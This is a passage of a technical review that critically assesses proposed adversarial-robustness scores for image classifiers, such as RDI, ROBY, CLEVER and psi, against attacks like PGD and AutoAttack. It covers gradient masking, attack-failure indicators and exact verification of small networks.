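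On the other four data sets, clean accuracy fails completely as a predictor of adversarial accuracy. On MNIST, the networks differ by less than one percentage point in clean accuracy but by 28 points in adversarial accuracy, and those with higher clean accuracy tend to have lower adversarial accuracy. RDI must therefore be measuring something other than clean accuracy there.

Clean accuracy may have succeeded on CIFAR-100 partly because of how successful attacks were counted. Song and colleagues define ASR as the number of errors on adversarial examples divided by the number of adversarial examples, and they mention no step that excludes images the network already got wrong. If they kept those images, a large part of the errors counted as successful attacks existed before the attack. AlexNet, for example, gets 34.6% of CIFAR-100 images wrong with no attack, and its average ASR is 87.7%.

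If adversarial accuracy includes images misclassified without any attack among its failures, dividing it by clean accuracy removes these errors and gives the share of correctly classified images that withstand the attacks. On CIFAR-100, this ratio has a correlation of 0.98 with clean accuracy and 0.93 with RDI. On Tiny-ImageNet, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.83, and RDI no longer gives quite the same order as the ratio. Counting these errors therefore explains little of clean accuracy's advantage over RDI on these two datasets.

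### How far could the attack move?

For CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues allowed PGD a budget of ε = 0.1 but gave it only ten steps of 0.0025. PGD can therefore move each pixel value by at most

10 × 0.0025 = 0.025

from where it starts. If it starts at the original image, it can use only a quarter of its budget. PGD often starts at a random point within the budget instead, as Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, describe it. That adds noise, but only the last 0.025 of movement goes where the gradient points. If one direction is the harmful one for a given pixel value, PGD reaches the limit on that side only when the random start happens to lie within 0.025 of it, which is one time in eight.

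RFGSM had the same settings. Only CIFAR-10 has this problem. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the steps add up to 0.4, more than the budget of 0.3, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet they add up to 0.01, exactly the budget.

The results look too good for networks with no defence. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Song and colleagues' six networks had adversarial accuracies of 9% to 25% at a budget three times as large. Robust accuracy can never rise with the budget, since a larger budget includes every smaller change. This comparison makes it very likely that the attacks failed, but doesn't prove it, because the architectures differ. A stronger attack would probably bring all six networks close to 0%.

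If so, the six networks have almost the same robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, and the 16-point range in the table reflects how quickly a weak attack succeeds against each one. That range could still be informative, because an attack that can move only 0.025 resembles a full attack with a smaller budget, and a network that resists it for longer may have larger r* values. But the network may just have gradients that are harder to follow. In that case, longer runs of PGD could easily change the ranking of these six, since they reduced accuracy unevenly across the networks that Huang and colleagues tested.

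In the published values, Square Attack succeeded more often than PGD on all 18 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although it had the same ε and no access to gradients. On CIFAR-10 its lead was between 1.6 and 6.8 percentage points, even with only 200 iterations, against 5,000 on MNIST. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples that existed. Averaging the attacks' results makes the networks look even more robust, because an image is robust only if it survives every attack within the budget.

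### Tight clusters without robustness

An advantage of RDI over several earlier scores is that multiplying all the feature vectors by 10 leaves it unchanged, because both distances are also multiplied by 10. But for any classifier, however fragile, it is easy to raise RDI without changing r*. Suppose the feature vector z contains one value per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest value. Adding a step that replaces z with softmax(cz), where c is a large positive number, keeps the classes in the same order, so every prediction stays the same, and so does r* for every input. But as c grows, every vector approaches 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest, so IntraD shrinks towards 0 and RDI rises towards 1.

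Training can have a similar effect. Mustafa and colleagues designed a defence that pulls the feature vectors of each class together and pushes the classes apart, a structure that RDI scores highly. They reported 46.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD with ε = 0.03, but RobustBench lists the defence's accuracy as 0.28% at 8/255, a nearly identical budget. *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (2020) also reported gains against PGD from training for clusters, and RobustBench lists its method, ClusTR, at 0.00%. Nobody seems to have published RDI values for these two networks, but both would have to be low to reflect the networks' robustness correctly. Song and colleagues suggest building RDI into training as an efficient way to make networks more robust. The record of these two defences gives reason to expect high RDI values from such training, but little reason to expect more robustness.

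Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the link between clustering and robustness in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. When ordinary training continues long enough, the feature vectors of the training images in each class gather almost at a single point. This is called neural collapse. The PGD attack still reduced the accuracy of such networks to 0%, by moving the vectors from one cluster to another. Networks trained with TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust accuracy, were robust even though their features collapsed roughly ten times less than those of other adversarially trained networks.

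These results concern training images, but RDI uses test images, where ordinary networks don't collapse in the same way. Su and colleagues also found that robustly trained networks clustered even less than ordinary ones on test images. Song and colleagues report the opposite for RDI, which was higher in almost all their adversarially trained networks than in the ordinary versions. The findings may differ because the two groups measured clustering differently. Song and colleagues' tables contain no attack results for the adversarially trained networks, so this part of the check shows only that adversarial training changed the score in the expected direction.

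### ROBY's two norms

A high correlation in the paper that introduces a score does not guarantee that others will find the same. Chen and colleagues tested ROBY on ten networks for each of three image collections and reported correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with ASR. In Song and colleagues' data, the correlation has the wrong sign on four of six data sets. Song and colleagues may have implemented ROBY differently, and they had an interest in making a rival score look poor, but Chen and colleagues also had an interest in making it look good.

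Chen and colleagues calculated ROBY with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances and ran PGD in both norms. These are the average correlations over the three collections:

| | ROBY with ℓ2 distances | ROBY with ℓ∞ distances |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of ℓ2 attacks | 0.976 | 0.973 |
| ASR of ℓ∞ attacks | 0.960 | 0.940 |

If each version of the score measured robustness in its own norm, the pairs of score and attack with matching norms should have the highest correlations. But the ℓ2 version correlated more strongly with ℓ∞ attacks than the ℓ∞ version did. Chen and colleagues call this surprising and interpret it as a sign that the score is transferable. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the score lacks discriminant evidence because it doesn't distinguish between two things it is supposed to measure separately.

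There was little reason to expect ROBY to agree better with an attack that uses the same norm, because ROBY's norm applies to distances between feature vectors, while an attack's norm applies to changes in pixels, and the two have no fixed relation. In the published values, both versions of ROBY and both attacks put the ten networks in the same order on all three collections, so every rank correlation is 1, whichever norms are paired. The gap between 0.960 and 0.940 is too small to mean anything with ten networks.

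Chen and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and adversarially trained networks is more worrying. Adversarial training lowered ROBY in 29 of 30 cases, as it should, but often by very little. On CIFAR-10, ResNet101 scored 0.2088 with ordinary training and 0.2061 with adversarial training, while the other nine adversarially trained networks scored 0.31 or higher. ROBY thus ranks an undefended ResNet101 as more robust than nine of the ten defended networks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the best-scoring undefended network also beats nine of the ten defended ones. A score can correctly rank each defended network above its own undefended version and still be useless for choosing between a defended network and a different, undefended one.

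### Reruns that would decide the rest

Song and colleagues' numbers support a narrow claim. Among the networks they tested, those with a higher RDI resisted these attacks better at these settings, and clean accuracy cannot explain why on four of the six data sets. Whether RDI tracks robustness is still open. The easiest way to find out more would be to attack the same six CIFAR-10 networks again with enough steps to use the whole budget. The test should include small budgets, such as 1/255 and 2/255, at which even an undefended network may still classify some images correctly. It should also record the smallest successful change for each image, because that can separate networks whose robust accuracy is 0% at the usual budgets. If RDI still ranked the networks correctly, the original conclusion would hold despite the weak attack. If the order changed, the original match on CIFAR-10 would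 have reflected the attack's failures.

A second rerun would calculate RDI for defended networks, using the more than 80 available in the library described in *RobustBench*. The test should include Mustafa and colleagues' defence and ClusTR, on which RDI is most likely to fail, and it should report clean accuracy for comparison. With 80 independent networks, a partial correlation of 0.5 after controlling for clean accuracy would have a confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.65, which would be enough to show that RDI adds information beyond clean accuracy.

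Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, comes closest to this second rerun but uses a different formula, which compares the average distance between pairs of class centres with the average spread and sets negative results to 0. On ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, Talluri reports a Kendall's τ of 0.82 with AutoAttack accuracy (recomputing it from the published values gives 0.87). However, three of the ten accuracies belong to other networks on RobustBench. For example, Talluri lists 64.58% for a WideResNet-28-10, but RobustBench lists that figure for the much larger WideResNet-106-16 from the same paper and 60.73% for the WideResNet-28-10. If the names are right and the accuracies wrong, τ falls to 0.56, below the 0.64 that clean accuracy reaches on the same ten networks. The names could be wrong instead, so the result is inconclusive until someone repeats it.

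Each architecture also needs several training runs. Two studies, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Song and colleagues, attacked MobileNetV2, ResNet50, ResNet101 and AlexNet on Fashion-MNIST, using PGD with the same ε, step size and number of steps. MobileNetV2 was the most robust of the four in Chen and colleagues' study, with an ASR of 81%, and the least robust in Song and colleagues' study, with 90%. Both studies used only one trained network per architecture, so neither can show how much of its ranking would stay the same after retraining.

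## What goes wrong when the attack used as proxy is weak?

The attacks in RDI's CIFAR-10 check probably failed because of their settings, and longer runs could fix that. An attack can also fail because of the network. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, but in some networks the gradient doesn't lead to adversarial examples even though they lie close by. This is called gradient masking, and it can be deliberate or accidental. The attack finds nothing, so the measured robust accuracy is high even though r* is still small. A new score that agrees with this result also overstates the network's robustness.

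### How gradients become useless

One cause is rounding. PGD usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. If z_i is the logit of class i, the gradient of this loss is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i∇z_i

When the network is almost certain of the correct answer, p_y is near 1 and the other probabilities are near 0, so the gradient is tiny. PGD in ℓ∞ can still use a tiny gradient, because it needs only the sign of each entry. But if the correct logit is more than about 100 above the others, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to exactly 0, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant causes this without changing any prediction or r*.

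*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that PGD was ineffective against one published CIFAR-10 defence because almost every entry of the gradient was 0. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give PGD usable gradients and a much more accurate result. Zero gradients can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read votes, found them in two trained networks and traced them to rounding, which often gave one class a confidence of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0.

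Gradients can also point the wrong way. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a network trained on adversarial examples from FGSM, the one-step attack. The network classified 71% of clean images correctly and 77% of images attacked with FGSM, but 0% of images attacked with PGD. In networks like this, the loss rises steeply close to the image and then falls again, so FGSM's single large step overshoots the peak.

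A weak attack can be a good proxy for most networks but a very poor one for the rest. In Gomes's published values for 25 CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.52. It rises to 0.92 without the six networks that Gomes identified as masking their gradients, though some of that increase follows from how the six were chosen, which was partly because the two attacks disagreed on them. Attacks that take more steps or avoid gradients do not always help. One of the six networks kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD, which takes more steps than FGSM, and 73% under SPSA, which uses only the network's outputs, but 39% under AutoAttack.

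### When the score and the attack fail together

If masked gradients mislead both the new score and the attack, they make the two agree better. Suppose the score S and the proxy P both contain true robustness R, a shared error M from masked gradients, and an error of their own:

S = R + M + E

P = R + M + F

If the four parts are uncorrelated, R, E and F each have a variance of 1, and M has a variance of m, then

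r(S,P) = (1 + m)/(2 + m)

r(S,R) = 1/√(2 + m)

| Variance of the shared error, m | r(S,P) | r(S,R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

As the shared error grows, the published correlation gets better and the score gets worse.

### How CLEVER works

CLEVER does not run an attack, but it does use gradients. For an image x that the network assigns to class c, let g_j be the logit of class c minus the logit of a rival class j. The prediction can change only when one of these margins falls to 0. Let L_j be the fastest rate at which g_j can change anywhere within a distance R of the image, known as a local Lipschitz constant. A margin of 2 that changes by at most 4 per unit of distance cannot reach 0 within a distance of 0.5. This gives

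CLEVER(x) = min( min_j g_j(x)/L_j , R )

Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes g_j and L_j equally, so CLEVER avoids the scaling problem that affects plain logit margins.

With the exact L_j, this formula would be a proven lower bound on r*. But L_j is the largest gradient norm in a region with thousands of dimensions, so Weng and colleagues estimate it. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points within R = 5 of the image and keep the largest gradient norm from each batch. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which says that the maximum of many independent draws can approach only three families of distribution. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end, a:

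G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^k) for y < a

Fitting this curve to the 500 maxima gives an estimate of a, which serves as L_j. This estimate can be higher than any gradient norm in the sample.

The curve fitted well on nearly all the images, by a standard statistical test. But it was fitted only to the gradients that the sampling found, so it could miss a steep region too small for any random point to land in. The sampling also rarely reaches the area close to the image, which matters most. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and in that many dimensions 95% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of its radius. Almost every uniformly drawn point is therefore at an ℓ2 distance of about 5 from the image, while the average distance at which CW fooled the four CIFAR-10 networks was between 0.16 and 0.29.

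Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores on 11 networks with the distances found by CW and by I-FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM. The average CLEVER scores were mostly below the attack distances, as lower bounds should be, but the rankings agreed less well. For the untargeted ℓ2 results, the rank correlation between CLEVER and CW, calculated from the published averages, is ρ = 0.8 on the four CIFAR-10 networks and 0.4 on the four MNIST networks.

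The check on individual images was stricter, because a lower bound can never exceed the distance to a real adversarial example. When CW targeted the least likely class, the CLEVER score exceeded the distance CW found on 4% of images for MobileNet and ResNet-50, and on 25% for Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues note that the differences on Inception-v3 were fairly small, but each of these scores is still too high. This check is least useful when gradients are masked, because the attack distances are then also too large and no longer reveal the error.

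### The staircase

Goodfellow described a network on which CLEVER would fail completely. Take any fragile network g, and round every input value up to the next of c levels before g receives it:

h(x) = ⌈cx⌉/c

f(x) = g(h(x))

With c = 255, the rounding makes almost no difference to an ordinary image, so f is about as fragile as g. But a staircase is flat between its jumps, so the gradient of f is 0 at practically every sampled point. The estimated L_j is then 0, and CLEVER gives its maximum score, R. PGD also gets a gradient of 0 and cannot move. The score and the attack results would therefore match perfectly, but both would wrongly indicate that a fragile network is extremely robust.

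CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. This makes the Lipschitz constant finite however narrow the ramps are, but if they are narrow enough, CLEVER's samples will almost always miss them.

The ramps have to be extremely narrow, though. Goodfellow illustrates the idea with ramps that take up a fifth of each step. On a CIFAR-10 image, about 614 of the 3,072 values at any sampled point would then be on a ramp, where the slope is five times the normal one, so the CLEVER score would typically fall. For all 512,000 sampled points to miss the ramps, the ramps would have to take up less than about one part in 1.6 billion of each step. The counterexample is mathematically sound, but 32-bit numbers cannot represent such narrow ramps, so on most computers they would turn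 back into jumps.

Goodfellow's argument also applies to networks that nobody designed to defeat CLEVER. Sigmoid units, which map any number to the range from 0 to 1, can saturate until their gradients round to 0. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed. This is why Goodfellow's objection that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it matters in practice.

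### What the reply answers

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is for evaluators who know how the network works and can get around a blocked gradient. They used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the rounding step when computing the output but ignores it when computing the gradient. This is reasonable when the rounded value is close to the original.

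They tested it on a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet, using 100 images and two transformations that block gradients. One cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. These are the average ℓ2 scores for three choices of target class:

| | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
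| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, whereas plain CLEVER would have given the 3-bit version the maximum score of 5. So the reply deals with the staircase, but only if the evaluator knows it is there.

Weng and colleagues go too far when they say that their results "remedy the concerns raised" by Goodfellow. They point out that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated output layer cannot affect it. Saturated units inside the network still can, however. They also argue that ordinary rounding in the outputs does little harm, because CLEVER gets its gradients by backpropagation, which applies the rules of calculus layer by layer. They add the condition "unless backpropagation fails", but CLEVER cannot detect when it does.

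BPDA could also make the score much larger than the defended network's r*. Cutting a colour channel to 3 bits rounds each value down to a multiple of 32, so raising a value from 31 to 32 changes the network's input from 0 to 32. The approximation treats this as a change of one level, so CLEVER with BPDA measures distance after the rounding. The experiment could not have detected this problem, because the paper gives CW distances for only one version of the network.

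### A disagreement that counted in a score's favour

In the next case, the standard attack was wrong and the new score was right. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, proposed the score

ψ(x) = 1 / max_δ KL(P(x), P(x + δ))

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and δ is any change within the budget. A network whose output barely changes gets a high ψ. Yu and colleagues obtain P by dividing the logits by the largest absolute logit, adding 1 and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This avoids softmax, whose rounding stops PGD.

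They tested two defences that work by making gradients vanish (defensive distillation and gradient inhibition), alongside an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. The table gives accuracy under three attacks. The CW version here takes 30 steps and uses the gap between logits as its loss.

| Data set and defence | FGSM | PGD | ψ | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 23.4% | 3.5% | 89.8 | 0.5% |
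| MNIST, distillation | 97.3% | 97.1% | 70.5 | 0.0% |
| MNIST, gradient inhibition | 98.3% | 97.8% | 87.0 | 0.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.3% | 92.3% | 958.4 | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 7.6% | 0.1% | 58.3 | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, distillation | 72.6% | 72.3% | 60.5 | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient inhibition | 79.8% | 79.7% | 70.0 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 55.7% | 39.6% | 182.6 | 38.7% |

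Distillation and gradient inhibition both ranked above adversarial training when robustness was measured with PGD. Their ψ scores were about as poor as with no defence, and the CW attack broke both almost completely, confirming those scores.

Suppose someone had used PGD to choose between ψ and accuracy under FGSM as a robustness score. In these values, accuracy under FGSM has a correlation with accuracy under PGD of 0.998 on MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10, while ψ manages only 0.27 and −0.09. Against CW the result reverses, with 0.33 and 0.04 for FGSM and over 0.99 for ψ on both data sets. The check against PGD would have picked the wrong score. (Each group of four contains only one robust network, so these values cannot show whether ψ ranks robust networks correctly.)

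A disagreement with the proxy can therefore support a score, but only if a stronger attack confirms that the score was right. An adversarial example is conclusive, since anyone can run it through the network and see the error. If ψ had rated distillation poorly and no attack had ever broken distillation, the disagreement would have remained unexplained.

ψ is not immune to such failures itself. Yu and colleagues find the maximum in its formula by following gradients, so ψ is in effect an attack with a different loss, and other kinds of masking could defeat it. Adding the same large number to every logit also changes no prediction, but it brings the normalised values closer together and can raise ψ without limit.

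### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual way to avoid relying on one weak attack is to run several different ones. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, combines four, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy and the other uses the difference of logits ratio:

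DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged, so that form of masking no longer works. The other two attacks are FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study from August 2026, still describes it as more reliable than standard PGD tests.

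RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its leaderboard of more than 120 models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard gives both the AutoAttack result and the best known accuracy, which may come from another attack. Both are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lower one is the better proxy. The maintainers also invite better attacks, which can lower the best known accuracy, so a reported correlation with RobustBench should include the date of the values.

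*RobustBench* restricts which models may enter, partly to exclude defences that merely make gradients useless, known as gradient masking. This improves the leaderboard but makes it a weaker test of a new score. A score that easily gives wrong results under gradient masking could still correlate well with the leaderboard, because few of the listed models mask gradients.

### Checking whether an attack worked

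AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model. An adaptive attack is designed for one particular defence, with a loss that covers all parts of that defence. Designing one takes skill and time, so researchers have built tools that show when an adaptive attack is needed.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six warning signs:

| Indicator | What has gone wrong | Suggested repair |
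|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is 0 or cannot be computed | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the input | Average the loss over many random copies |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different point | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still changing noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
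| Transfer failure | The altered input fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

Silent success is a simple programming error, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. They applied the indicators to seven defences whose original tests had reported robust accuracies between 32% and 95%. After they repaired the attacks, the robust accuracies were between 0% and 9%.

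The same experiments show why AutoAttack needs more than one loss. Against defensive distillation, APGD with cross-entropy left 99% accuracy, while APGD with DLR left 0%. Against another defence, cross-entropy left 3% and DLR left 68%. Against k-WTA, a defence that makes the loss extremely bumpy, the two attacks left 35% and 28%, while an attack that averaged the loss over random copies left 9%.

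An indicator can also raise a false alarm. Pintor and colleagues tested six models with good reputations, and APGD failed on some of the ten images they tried for each model, even with no limit on how much it could change the image. They concluded that the published evaluations were unreliable. One of these models came from a paper by Carmon and colleagues, and when Gomes ran PGD without a limit on a network from the same paper, its accuracy fell to 0%. The alarm may therefore reflect how Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited APGD. They acknowledge that a lack of alarms does not prove robustness either.

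RobustBench uses a simpler check, flagging a model when its accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks, because an attack with less information about the model should not be the stronger one. The RDI results on three data sets fit this pattern.

### Planting an example for the attack to find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack by giving it a problem known to have a solution. For each test image, they keep all of the network's layers except the last. They draw some random points well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge, then train a new last layer to put the two groups in different classes. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every point at the edge is an adversarial example for the original image. They then run the attack on this modified network. The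 attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. All 13 evaluations were too weak, and 11 failed the test. In the evaluation of Sarkar and colleagues' defence, the attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time, because a coding error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing the error and running PGD for 75 steps instead of 20 made the attack pass every time and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. Yang and colleagues' defence used a detector to reject altered images, but the original attack ignored the detector. An adaptive attack that also imitated the internal features of normal images cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

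Two weak evaluations passed the test. One attacked the network's own prediction instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test cannot detect this flaw because the modified network classifies every original image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each attack with random search and starting with the hardest version of the test.

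The test caught 11 out of 13 weak attacks, but that figure doesn't show how often it rejects good ones. The improved attacks on the same 13 defences provide some evidence on this. Four of them also failed the test even though they had broken the defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that still stronger attacks exist. A failed test is therefore a reason to improve the attack, but it doesn't show that the attack's result is badly wrong.

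The test is most useful when applied to every network in the comparison, because an attack may pass on nine networks and fail on the tenth, and that one result could change the correlation considerably.

### Which attack to trust

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark mentioned earlier, graded several versions of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could query a network at most 2,000 times per image, counting both output and gradient calculations.

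To grade an attack, AttackBench plots robust accuracy against the budget. A stronger attack pushes the curve down sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. If A is that area for the attack being graded, A* is the area when the best result from any attack is used for each image, ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the pooled attacks break every image, then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

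For example, if clean accuracy is 90% and the pooled attacks succeed on every input by a perturbation size of 0.05, then ρε₀ is 0.045. If the pooled area is 0.015 and one attack's area is 0.025, that attack's optimality is (0.045 − 0.025)/(0.045 − 0.015), or 67%. The attack's final grade is its average optimality over all the networks.

The best ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, a version of APGD, scored 97.6%, and no attack reached 100% in any norm. Small differences in code had large effects. APGD did much worse in one library than in another because the weaker version restarted the search five times and used up its queries. The original code was not always the best. For ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% and a library version scored 95.9%. One difference between them was the loss function.

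A* is the weak point because it comes from the attacks themselves. AttackBench includes only gradient-based attacks, so if a network defeated them all in the same way, A* would be too large and mediocre attacks could score close to 100%. Cinà and colleagues keep an online leaderboard that they can update without rerunning old attacks, so a new attack that finds smaller changes lowers the other attacks' scores.

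These tools work best on image classifiers with ordinary layers, and new defences keep appearing that they can't handle. Some recent defences clean each image with a generative or compression model before classifying it. *Keep It Real* (2025) attributes the apparent robustness of one compression defence to gradient masking, but judges the robustness of another to be partly genuine. Talluri's April 2026 review describes work by Kassis and colleagues on defences based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. According to the review, this work showed that standard tests had computed the gradients incorrectly, a problem fixed in the group's tool, DiffBreak. The review found no single procedure that could handle gradient masking in deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems alike.

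## Where can a score be compared with a known answer?

Researchers can calculate r* exactly for some models and test a new score against that value instead of against the result of an attack. The simplest of these models are linear classifiers, and solvers can also calculate r* for small neural networks and decision trees. To test a score on a larger model, researchers can plant a known weakness in it.

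### Linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier decides by the sign of w·x + b. A change δ shifts that value by w·δ, which is at most the size of δ times the dual norm of w. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, the dual of ℓ∞ is the sum of the absolute values, and the dual of ℓ1 is the largest absolute value. The prediction flips when the shift cancels w·x + b, so for a correctly classified input

r*(x) = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w)

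If w = (3, −4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), then w·x = 2, and r* is 2/5 = 0.4 in ℓ2, 2/7 ≈ 0.286 in ℓ∞ and 2/4 = 0.5 in ℓ1. In ℓ∞, the nearest point on the boundary is (12/7, 9/7), which differs from x by 2/7 in each coordinate. With more than two classes, the same formula gives a distance for each rival class, and r* is the smallest. If input values are bounded, as pixel values are, r* can be larger than the formula gives, because the nearest boundary point may be out of range.

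Researchers can run this test first on any proposed score. It takes almost no compute, and they can generate as many models as they need. With 1,000 random linear classifiers, a correlation of 0.8 between the score and the known answer would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.82.

Logit margins fail this test. They rank the inputs of any one linear classifier perfectly, but they can't be compared across classifiers because they grow with the scale of w and b, while r* does not. The one-input example on which GREAT Score and the Fisher-information score gave misleading results was also a linear classifier. CLEVER passes because the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere. The gradient's ℓ2 norm is 5 at every sampled point, and the score is exactly 2/5. However, CLEVER fails on Goodfellow's staircase, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement.

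### Exact distances for small ReLU networks

Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, the solver applied to the aircraft networks, to measure how close an attack comes to the true minimum distance to an adversarial example (*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, 2017). They started from an example found by the CW attack and repeatedly halved the interval containing the true distance until it was narrower than 0.001. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this method the "ground truth attack".

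Their network read handwritten digits with 97% accuracy and had fewer than 100 hidden units. They took ten images and, for each, looked for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine wrong labels. These are the average ℓ∞ distances for the runs that finished:

| Network | Runs finished | CW distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarially trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

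The exact method improved on CW by about 12% on average for both networks, which is reassuring about CW, but the errors were uneven. In many cases the true distance was 30% or 40% smaller than CW's, and when CW did badly on an image with one target label, it often did badly with the others too. The gradient had initially led CW away from the nearest adversarial example, and random starting points helped little. A score that disagrees with CW about a particular image could therefore be right.

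The finished runs, which gave the exact answers, were also mostly cases where an adversarial example was close by. The published averages imply a mean CW distance of about 0.078 for the 52 unfinished runs on the ordinary network, nearly twice the 0.042 for the finished ones.

The same method can confirm that two groups of networks differ in robustness. In the 35 cases where the method finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, although the distance shrank in 7 of them. Because the distances are exact, no future attack can change these results for those cases.

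### Exact robust accuracy by mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used a faster method. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z and output y, where z always lies between l and u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1

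The constraints force y to equal z if a is 1 and to equal 0 if a is 0. A solver then searches for the smallest input change that makes the whole network output a wrong class. It first lets each a take fractional values, which gives an easier linear problem, and then splits the problem into the cases a = 0 and a = 1 where necessary.

Most ReLUs need no such variable. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. In one network with 48,064 ReLUs, only 312 per image were uncertain on average. The number of uncertain units affects the running time more than the size of the network does. Of two networks with the same 4,804-unit design, the one with 121 uncertain units took 3.5 seconds per image and the one with 546 took 136 seconds.

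Tjeng and colleagues determined, for several MNIST classifiers, whether each test image is misclassified either unaltered or after some change within the budget. The share of images that are is the classifier's exact adversarial error. The convolutional network in the table is a single design, trained separately for each budget.

| Network | ε | Error found by PGD | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|
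| Convolutional | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD was nearly right at the smallest budget. At the largest, it put robust accuracy at about 61% when the true figure was 51%.

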